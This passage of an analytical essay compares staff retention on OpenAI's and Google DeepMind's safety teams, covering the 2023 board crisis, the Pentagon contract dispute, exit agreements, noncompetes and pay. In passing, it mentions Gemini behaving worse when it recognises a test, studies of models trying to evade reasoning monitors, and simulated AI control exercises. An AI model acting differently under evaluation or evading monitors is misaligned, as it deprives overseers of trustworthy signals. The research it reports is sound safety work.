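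Carlini's account is good evidence of a loss of freedom, but it may not describe what the safety team experienced. He was comparing DeepMind with Google Brain, where he had started, whereas Krakovna and Everitt had always worked under DeepMind's rules. The safety team has also published findings unflattering to Google. Shah and Farquhar mention a paper showing that Gemini can behave worse when it recognises a test, in this case because it interpreted the test as one of strategic skill. Researchers reportedly found it hard to write about this kind of product weakness. However, most of the team's work on safeguards and most of its recent experiments on debate are unpublished.

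Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's growing difficulty in hiring and keeping staff coincided with the tighter rules. His company's published ratios do not show whether one caused the other. They compare only spring 2023 with summer 2026, so they cannot show whether the decline sped up after April 2025.

At OpenAI, the clearest complaint about publishing came from Brundage. He wrote that OpenAI's prominence and the number of people who reviewed what it published made it hard for him to write about everything he thought important. He accepted that companies need some limits and had helped to write OpenAI's own, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He had other reasons for leaving too. He wanted to be less biased, believed people took warnings about AI less seriously when they came from the industry, and thought he had already given OpenAI's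 executives and board much of the advice he had to give. He couldn't say which reason mattered most.

Brundage left on good terms. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Obsolete suggests that he may have softened his criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining. Meyer thinks Brundage may have resented losing parts of his job to newly hired senior staff. Both suggestions are guesses, and Brundage's own explanation is enough to account for his decision.

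He had also lost most of the OpenAI colleagues he used to publish with. Obsolete found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company, though it may have counted some people twice. If they had left at OpenAI's company-wide rate, about 11 would have remained after five years.

OpenAI's leaders could be sensitive about safety publications even when the company had no right to review them. In 2023 Sam Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an academic paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was not an employee, but staff who later heard about this may have become more cautious.

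### Influence on launches

OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, according to Meyer, who cites people familiar with the matter. That may be enough for some tests, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem or repeat an experiment. OpenAI presented the model the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned. Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

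Safety and policy staff at OpenAI had more influence on other occasions. Brundage's teams started the company's programme of inviting outsiders to attack its models before release and led work on its first safety reports. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests, although David Robinson complained the following month about the speed of launches.

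Less is known about DeepMind before 2024. Since then its safety team has become more involved with products. Shah and Farquhar write that it helped build probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect misuse of Gemini. It has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company. Shah and Farquhar believe the Frontier Safety Framework led Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them. None of this shows that the team could delay a launch.

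Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it was supposed to provide. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over the late report. They asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. These cases give little reason to think that DeepMind's safety researchers had much more control over launches than OpenAI's, although a late or missing report does not mean that a company skipped the tests.

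### Who named a loss of freedom

If research freedom were the main reason for the difference, many of those who left OpenAI should have said they lacked it. Few did.

| Person | Laboratory | What was lacking | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Computing power and priority for safety | Technical safety |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Freedom to publish and time for his own subjects | Policy |
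| Nicholas Carlini | DeepMind | Freedom to publish | Security |

Of the ten people who have resigned from OpenAI's safety and policy teams since the start of 2024 and gave a reason, only Leike and Brundage clearly cited a loss of freedom. John Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. At DeepMind, none of the four safety researchers with a known reason for leaving (Geoffrey Irving, Alex Turner, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels) cited a loss of freedom.

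Two out of ten is not very different from none out of four. If the employer made no difference, the probability that both complaints would come from OpenAI is

$$\frac{10}{14} \times \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.49$$

Counting Robinson as a third case, because he thought launches came too fast, lowers the figure to 0.33. But the count gives every departure equal weight, and Leike led the team that lost the most people. Others who left Superalignment that summer without saying why had worked under the same shortage.

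Two other people might belong in the count. Christiano left OpenAI to do more theoretical work, but did not say the company had stopped him from doing it. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on Google's military contracts, but Google did not adopt it, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He lacked influence over those contracts, which is different from lacking freedom in his research.

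Another test is whether DeepMind's long-serving researchers left once their freedom had narrowed, and several did not. Krakovna was still there in November 2026, 19 months after the Financial Times reported the stricter rules. Shah, Farquhar and Neel Nanda were there in July 2026, after the team had moved closer to Gemini. The safety team's first known departure after the Financial Times report was Turner's, 14 months later, and he resigned over the Pentagon deal.

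This suggests that wide freedom was not necessary to keep them, at least for a year or two. But of these researchers, Everitt would have had the most to lose from a move toward products, and the last firm evidence that he was at DeepMind dates from April 2025, the same month as the report. The team continued his line of research, which makes it more likely that he stayed.

### Did distance from products keep people?

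DeepMind's safety researchers may have stayed partly because they had little to do with its products. Researchers who study future systems have few arguments with the people launching this year's model, so they are less likely to lose one and resign. Working apart from the products may also have limited what they could change, in which case DeepMind's higher retention would partly be a sign of weak influence.

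Events at OpenAI offer some support for this explanation. After Sutskever and Leike resigned, the company moved Superalignment's researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be "cloistered", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Holmes thought the change might help, but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt it. Several members of the team left within three months, but they had just lost both their leaders, so it is impossible to say how much the move contributed.

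By its own account, DeepMind's team kept its distance from Gemini's priorities, and its decision to change course implies that its leaders now see more value in working on current models. But some of its conceptual work did affect practice. Many researchers regarded a model's written reasoning as useless for safety because it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The team argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks, and that when a task is too hard to do without writing the steps down, the necessary information has to appear in the text, where a monitor can look for it. The team then tested the argument and found that models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks. Shah and Farquhar believe this helped persuade the industry that written reasoning is worth preserving, though they are judging their own work.

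Closeness to products can also attract researchers. Carlini turned down the chance to start a nonprofit and decided against a university career, although either would probably have given him more freedom than a company. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of powerful models before their release. Before accepting, he spent well over 20 hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers, and obtained assurances about his research that he admitted other people might not get.

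## Whether conflict with leadership explains the difference

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but had to reinstate him within five days. The largest wave of departures among its safety staff followed in 2024. DeepMind had no such crisis, and two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, helped lead it from 2010 onward. Conflict with leaders is the best explanation so far of when people left OpenAI. It explains less well why people stayed at DeepMind, where hundreds of employees objected to a military contract in 2026 but very few resigned over it.

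### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or country. People can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to put things right, which he called voice. They tend to leave when they think objecting is useless, but loyalty to the organisation delays their exit and gives them longer to object.

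A simple inequality, which is not Hirschman's own, shows how these ideas fit together. An unhappy employee stays as long as

$$S + pB + L \ge X$$

where $S$ is the value of the job as it is, $B$ is the value of the change they want, $p$ is their estimate of the chance that objecting will bring it about, $L$ is loyalty and $X$ is what they expect to gain by leaving. Someone may therefore resign when the job itself has not changed, because an event has lowered $p$. Two people may also stay for quite different reasons, one because the job is good and the other because there is nowhere better to go.

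Hirschman also saw that exit can damage voice. When the people who cared most about quality left public schools and Nigeria's railways, their departure did not force any improvement, and it removed those most likely to demand one. A laboratory that can easily replace its safety researchers is in a similar position.

He contrasted immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they left, with émigrés, who keep fighting it from outside. Several people who left OpenAI behaved like émigrés. A safety researcher who resigns is still affected by what the company builds.

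### The board crisis of November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified to this in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against the company. He added that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal was not feasible for most of that time. Press accounts of his testimony at the trial in May 2026 differ slightly. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes him as only thinking about his concerns for that long.

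Removing Sam Altman became feasible in 2023, after three directors had resigned for unrelated reasons. The board could act by simple majority, so the resignations reduced the votes needed from five of nine to four of six. Sutskever and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, together had four votes.

Sutskever took his concerns to Toner. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

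Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One item concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked the company lawyer whose opinion was at issue, and he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But Murati herself later testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

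The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Safety was part of this, since she had said in 2024 that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. But the four directors were not a united safety faction. Sutskever had once supported removing Toner over her paper criticising OpenAI, and he thought Dario Amodei's demands in the earlier disputes had been unfair.

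| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The four directors dismiss Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid", and make Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, resigns. |
| 18–19 November | Executives tell the board that OpenAI will not survive without Altman. The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever opposes. They appoint an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive. |
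| 20 November | 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs their letter. Microsoft offers Altman and his colleagues jobs. |
| 21–22 November | Altman returns as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their seats on the board. |

Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. When the executives said that OpenAI would collapse, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever was sure it was not, which probably explains why he changed sides. He does not seem to have changed his mind about Altman. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he defended at the trial his part in the dismissal, although he had publicly regretted it in 2023. By the time of the trial, he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had little financial reason to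 damage its chief executive, but he also ran a rival company.

Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A law firm investigated for the new board, which announced in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI published no written report. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury in Musk's case took less than two hours to side with OpenAI and Altman. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

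### OpenAI's safety staff after the crisis

The staff letter is the strongest evidence on OpenAI's side. About 97% of employees signed it, and people who thought their chief executive was dishonest would not normally offer to follow him to another company. But employees had other reasons to sign. The crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

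Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, gave a different reason for signing when she testified at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity had drawn her to the company. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart, and she feared that its staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Some of her colleagues may also have signed because they thought the alternative was worse. When OpenAI closed her team in 2024, about half of its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

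The letter's threat to leave worked because nearly everyone made it at once and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The Superalignment team was far too small to put that kind of pressure on OpenAI, and those who resigned in 2024 mostly did so one at a time.

After the crisis, it was much harder for a worried researcher to hope that the nonprofit board would step in if the company became reckless. The directors had used their strongest power and lost, three of the four who voted for the dismissal were off the board, and Sutskever, the safety team's most senior ally, had stopped coming to work. Sutskever's memo was still secret, so staff could not have judged Altman by it, but they could all see that he had won. Goldman and Kahn wrote the following May that safety had clearly remained a point of contention at OpenAI after Altman's return.

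Richard Ngo's stated reason for leaving fits this loss of confidence. But Daniel Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have started his distrust.

The timing fits, although Jan Leike stayed for another six months. Loyalty could explain the delay, but so could the hope of getting the promised computing power. Hirschman's theory is hard to test on this point, because loyalty could explain almost any delay.

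The reasons people gave publicly support the conflict explanation less strongly than the timing does. Of the ten people who have resigned from OpenAI's safety and policy teams since the start of 2024 and explained why, three (Leike, Kokotajlo and Ngo) clearly described a dispute with the leadership or a loss of trust in the company. So did one (Alex Turner) of the four DeepMind safety researchers whose reasons for leaving are known. Conflict was therefore about as common a reason at DeepMind as at OpenAI, though most of the people who left OpenAI that summer never gave a reason.

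The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 sought to make objecting safer. Its demands suggest that the signatories had stopped believing private complaints worked and did not think resigning was enough. Many signed anonymously, which suggests that they expected retaliation. Since most had worked at OpenAI, the letter is some evidence that fear of retaliation was greater there than at DeepMind. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 again concerned what staff may share with outsiders.

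### Alex Turner's campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind's leaders had their own long conflict with Google over independence, but they negotiated in private, and researchers did not have to take sides. Hassabis did not step down as chief executive until August 2026. A few months earlier, some of his staff had openly fought the company over a contract with the Pentagon.

Most of what follows comes from Turner, who led much of that campaign and resigned when it failed. Press reports confirm the public events and the existence of a petition, but not his private conversations.

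Turner first opposed Google's business with the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. In February he wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied. Later that month the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, with no specific ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner then set out to stop Google from agreeing to the Pentagon's demand.

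His plan depended on the threat of resignation. He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but could not risk losing Dean, who helped lead its Gemini models. He also distrusted large coalitions, because he thought Google could offer a few senior members big bonuses to stay, and the others, unsure who was still committed, would give up. So he concentrated on Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

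Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately, and within two days he and a few friends had collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that signatures from Google employees had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about the company.

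Turner then used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts. A seven-person review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on each contract and could delay it by up to ten days. Google could overrule the body, but would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. The proposal allowed missile defence but not weapons that choose targets without human control. Turner suggested over lunch that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

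On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to their own staff, who seemed keen but said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. At 11:45 one night in late April, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) confirms the broad outline. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. It could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms, and argue that refusing would bring legal and business risks.

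Turner left on 9 June without another job. He wrote that after the deal he "just couldn't do any more work". But he had started to think about leaving in February, partly because he thought he might do better safety research elsewhere. He believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had refused the deal, which suggests that it mainly hastened his departure.

Turner's conclusions about other people are less reliable than his account of his own actions. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean might have made the threat and failed to change the contract. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, although Google could then have declined the contract. Dean left in August to start a company, and there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract.

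The dispute was also only partly about the kind of safety that Turner's team worked on. He objected mainly to weapons and surveillance, though he did argue that a model with bad intentions would be harder to catch inside a classified military network, because Google's staff could not monitor Gemini's written reasoning there.

On this issue, protest achieved more at OpenAI than at DeepMind. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract after Anthropic's refusal and, according to Nolan, faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers may have mattered more than employees, but the episode fits poorly with the idea that DeepMind's leaders listen and OpenAI's don't.

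### The union bid

In 2018 Google gave way to its staff over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 an open letter against the new deal gathered about 600 signatures at first and later around a thousand, but did not change the decision. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists they once used to organise.

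Some of DeepMind's British staff turned to unions instead. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as representatives of about 1,000 people connected with the London office. They wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff stop work on products such as Gemini.

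The vote was open only to the CWU's members at DeepMind, and according to the union, 98% of those members supported the bid. If 100 of the 1,000 people the union wanted to represent had been members, for example, that would have meant 98 supporters, or fewer than one in ten. DeepMind said that it valued constructive dialogue and that the process was at a very early stage.

The union bid was small, but it shows that some employees preferred to stay and challenge leadership. One researcher told Nolan that the aim was to regain leverage, perhaps through a seat on an ethics review or even on Alphabet's board.

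### What low turnover shows

DeepMind's long-serving safety researchers may trust their leaders, or they may get what they want by objecting in private. They may also disagree with the company and have given up trying to change it. Turnover would be low in all three cases.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What has happened at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in leaders | Anonymous surveys in which staff who know about disputed decisions still express confidence | Josh Engels said he had enjoyed working there, but about 250 people signed the petition to Dean |
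| Effective private objection | Records of decisions that changed after staff objected | Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, but signed the Pentagon deal |
| Acquiescence | Staff who disagree, stop objecting and stay | Few resigned over the deal, but some went on to seek a union |

Turnover would have hidden even the large dispute of 2026. Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over the contract, a security director in Google's Android division. At DeepMind's company-wide rate, about 29 of the 250 petitioners would leave within a year for all sorts of reasons:

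$$250 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{0.78}\right) \approx 29$$

One or two extra resignations would be invisible beside that number. A company could have hundreds of unhappy researchers and still report excellent retention.

Researchers may also stay despite disagreeing with leadership. Hirschman was struck by how rarely American officials resign over policies they oppose. They may hope to do some good by remaining, and so may safety researchers. Turner thinks this hope is mistaken. He argues that if people who have pledged to oppose autonomous weapons stay when their employer sells unrestricted AI to the military, managers learn that they will never act and give their next objection less weight. Hirschman's account of the railways supports staying, since the most determined critics can't object from inside once they have left. Both arguments may be right, because a threat to leave has to be believable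 but loses its force once the person leaves and the company finds a replacement.

The evidence about the safety team supports a mixture of trust and private influence better than acquiescence. Engels spoke well of DeepMind when he left, and Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar credit their team with some influence on Google's safeguards. But Shah and Farquhar were recruiting, and Turner does not say how many of the 250 petitioners worked on safety. Minutes of meetings where the team's advice did or did not change a launch would be much better evidence than this testimony.

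### Cause or symptom

Commercial pressure caused many of the disputes at OpenAI, including those over the Microsoft deal and Leike's computing power. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he was right, anyone running OpenAI would have had to disappoint some of the people who had joined a nonprofit.

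But the most serious accusations were about honesty, and commercial pressure doesn't force a chief executive to tell two colleagues different things. The accusations also came from people with different interests. Murati, who ran products rather than safety research, gave Sutskever most of his evidence. Anthropic faced similar commercial pressure but kept more of its staff.

The timing of departures at OpenAI also suggests that conflict had its own effect, since the wave of departures followed the board crisis rather than the earlier rise in commercial pressure after ChatGPT. The broken promise of computing power also contributed, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the crisis. Most likely, commercial pressure created the disagreements, and the board's defeat then convinced some safety staff that they could not win them.

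Turner's case was similar but smaller in scale. Google agreed to a contract for weapons and surveillance that he opposed, and he resigned after every route for objecting had failed. Most of his colleagues on the safety team saw the same decision and stayed. They had not lost a powerful ally or a promised budget, and the contract did not stop them from doing their own research.

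## Whether pay, exit terms, rival employers and hiring explain the difference

Two laboratories could treat safety equally well and still lose researchers at different rates because their contracts, pay or nearby rival employers differed, or because one had hired people who were more worried to begin with. Competition from rival employers is the best supported of these explanations. OpenAI's safety researchers had an attractive alternative in their own city more than two years before DeepMind's had anything similar in London. OpenAI's pay and exit terms should have encouraged people to stay, which makes its losses harder to explain.

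### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn in stages. People who leave a company normally keep the equity they have already earned, which is called vested equity. For years, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose theirs unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which reproduces part of a Vox report, describes this as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

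Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, she wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, so former employees could not explain why they were silent.

*OpenAI fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews the documents Piper published. The original contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but OpenAI told at least one person to sign within seven and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer. It extended the deadline when people objected. When employees questioned the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that it might exclude them from future share sales. This was also a serious threat, because OpenAI was private and staff could sell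 their shares only in sales the company arranged, called tender offers. A lawyer who writes employment agreements told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, but that a seven-day deadline was highly unusual.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, and he wrote that it would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to keep OpenAI's secrets under an agreement he had signed when he joined, but he took on no new obligations. According to Mowshowitz, everyone who left before him had signed the exit agreement.

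After the Vox report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Mowshowitz doubts that he didn't know, because Altman had signed company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, but its chief operating officer signed exit papers with the old wording as late as 29 April.

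By 20 May OpenAI was rewriting its exit contract, as Davies (2024) reported in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*. Three days later it told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, though he could not have counted on this when he refused to sign.

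Quartz reported that the release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Mowshowitz thought senior people such as Dario Amodei might have negotiated these. That could help explain why Anthropic's founders said so little about OpenAI in 2021. But Amodei publicly accused OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty in 2026, so any agreement he signed does not seem to restrain him now.

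The exit agreements cannot explain why OpenAI lost more safety researchers than DeepMind. A worried researcher who resigned had to give up either the right to speak or a large sum of money, but could avoid that choice by staying. The agreements should therefore have kept some people at OpenAI and persuaded others to leave quietly. Without the agreements, the gap between the labs might have been wider.

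The timing of the departures gives some support to the idea that the exit terms kept people from leaving. Of the 18 safety and policy staff in the earlier count for 2024, six had left by mid-May and as many as 12 left after OpenAI changed the terms. Mowshowitz's list of departures up to that point adds a seventh early leaver, Ryan Lowe. But Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the same month, and learning about the agreements may have made some employees trust the company less. It is impossible to separate these effects.

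The old exit terms are also a poor explanation for most of the later silence. Eleven people have resigned since the start of 2024 without a known reason. Seven left between May and August 2024, when OpenAI was already giving up its power to punish them, and four left in 2025 or 2026.

### DeepMind's noncompete clauses

DeepMind reportedly used noncompete clauses, which bar leavers from joining a rival for a set time. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that these clauses often lasted six months for researchers on projects such as Gemini and a year for senior researchers. Some spent this time on "garden leave", with full pay and no work. British law allows noncompete clauses if they are a reasonable way to protect an employer's business, but California bans them.

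OpenAI, based in San Francisco, could not forbid anyone to join Anthropic, but it had a rule with a similar effect. Until June 2024 it barred former employees who worked for competitors from taking part in its share sales, which could make such a move expensive.

A noncompete clause should discourage researchers from moving to other laboratories, even if they are paid for a year of leave, because they would miss a year of a fast-moving field and the new employer may not wait. The clause should matter much less to someone who wants to work for a government or a nonprofit.

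The best-known departures from DeepMind's safety team fit this pattern. Since 2023, Geoffrey Irving has gone to a government institute and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels to nonprofits, while Alex Turner left without a job. By contrast, at least five people who have left OpenAI since the start of 2024 went to other AI companies, three of them to Anthropic. But it is unclear whether any of the four from DeepMind had a noncompete clause, and Engels had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The DeepMind team's leaders say that many of its less prominent members have moved to those two companies.

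The clauses are a weak explanation for the long careers of DeepMind's early researchers. The reports about the clauses date from 2025. Leike and Richard Ngo had both moved from DeepMind to OpenAI years before, so the clauses either did not apply to them or did not stop them.

A rough calculation shows how far paid leave could have inflated DeepMind's measured retention. Suppose that every leaver spent $m$ months on paid leave and continued to list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn. SignalFire would then have counted people who resigned in the last $m$ months before the two-year mark as still employed. Its figure of 78% would really be the retention rate after $24 - m$ months. If people left at a constant rate, the true two-year rate would be

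$$0.78^{24/(24-m)}$$

| Paid leave for every leaver | True two-year retention at DeepMind |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 6 months | 72% |
| 9 months | 67% |
| 12 months | 61% |

The leave clauses probably account for at most a few of the 11 percentage points between DeepMind and OpenAI, because they reportedly covered only some AI researchers, while SignalFire's figure covers all staff. In the extreme case where everyone had nine months of leave, DeepMind's figure would fall to OpenAI's 67%.

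### Pay

Google's shares trade on the stock market, so DeepMind researchers can sell vested shares whenever they like, before or after resigning. Of their shares, only the unvested ones give them a reason to stay, because they normally lose those when they leave. OpenAI's staff also lose unvested equity when they leave, but until June 2024 they had an extra reason to stay, because the company gave current employees much better chances to sell than former employees.

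CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes the old limits, which applied in at least two tender offers, and how they changed. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) gives the limits in a later offer funded by SoftBank. The table lists both sets.

| Seller | Most they could sell under the old rules | Most they could sell in December 2024 |
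|---|---|---|
| Current employee | $10 million | $10 million |
| Former employee | $2 million | $10 million, with at least $2 million guaranteed |
| Former employee at a competitor | Nothing | As for other former employees |

Under the old rules, someone with $10 million in vested shares who left for Anthropic could not have sold any of them in the next offer. After the change, they could sell nearly as much as if they had stayed. Current employees still had priority if people wanted to sell more shares than the buyers would take.

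The December sale was open to about 400 current and former employees who had received their shares more than two years earlier. Their eligible shares were worth $2 billion, an average of about $5 million per person, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell as much as they could, former employees would have been left with all $400 million of unsold shares. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's main competitor, seemed to qualify.

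Current OpenAI staff also had a smaller advantage over former staff. The company had run donation rounds, in which employees could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit, but former employees could not count on being included. CNBC could not tell whether this had changed. The advantage would matter most to researchers who planned to give away much of their money.

OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled during 2024 to $157 billion. People who resigned that spring still gained from any vested shares, but they gave up unvested shares just before those doubled in value. Nolan cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and at least $20 million in extra equity, to stop them from joining Sutskever's new company.

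Money can also make leaving easier, because a researcher who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to take a nonprofit salary or none. Some of OpenAI's safety staff may have been in this position by 2024, though none seems to have mentioned it publicly. A large unsold stake may instead make leaving harder.

Private shares do not stop everyone from leaving, though. Andrew Ho, a researcher who was not known for safety work, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company. He had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not sell until after its stock market listing and a further waiting period. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he said the shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He thought they might well lose half their value and were unlikely to double, and he advised his former colleagues to sell whatever they could.

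On balance, pay should have helped OpenAI keep its safety researchers and made DeepMind's more likely to leave. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan in 2026 that people were leaving partly for the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. This may help explain why DeepMind found it harder to keep its staff by then, but it can't explain why DeepMind had kept more of them earlier. Neither safety team's pay is public, so DeepMind might have paid its safety researchers unusually well.

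### Rival employers in San Francisco and London

Before 2021, researchers who left OpenAI and still wanted to do safety research on the largest models had few other employers. One was DeepMind, but joining it usually meant moving to London, as Irving did in about 2019. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in San Francisco. People still at OpenAI could then continue the same sort of research without moving home, and they could join colleagues they knew and ask them what the new company was like.

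Anthropic made leaving more attractive to unhappy researchers, relative to Hirschman's alternative of speaking up. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI, whereas a senior DeepMind researcher with a one-year noncompete clause would have had to wait for it to expire.

The timing of departures counts against the idea that Anthropic drew safety staff away from OpenAI. The people who left in 2020 and 2021 created Anthropic, so it cannot have attracted them. It had existed for nearly three years before the wave of departures in 2024, yet no safety staff are known to have left OpenAI in 2023. An attractive rival makes it easier to leave, but these dates suggest that people also had other reasons.

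A nearby rival doesn't always cause high turnover either. Anthropic's employees could move to OpenAI just as easily, yet Anthropic kept more of its staff than OpenAI did. The difference was probably that safety researchers found Anthropic more attractive. They may have preferred it because of how OpenAI treated safety, in which case this explanation partly overlaps with the earlier ones.

London had no similar employer when Anthropic started. The UK AI Security Institute became an option for safety researchers there in late 2023, when Irving left DeepMind to join it. At first the institute was only a partial substitute for a laboratory. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when its staff began to study AI control, no company had safeguards for them to test, so they had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to monitor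 their own AI systems with such safeguards.

Irving decided to return to California for family reasons even though he calls the institute his favourite job so far, which shows that where people want to live can outweigh how much they like their employer. DeepMind may have kept some of its early researchers because they had settled in London and did not want to move to California. There is no direct evidence of this, and it is unclear how many members of the safety team lived in London.

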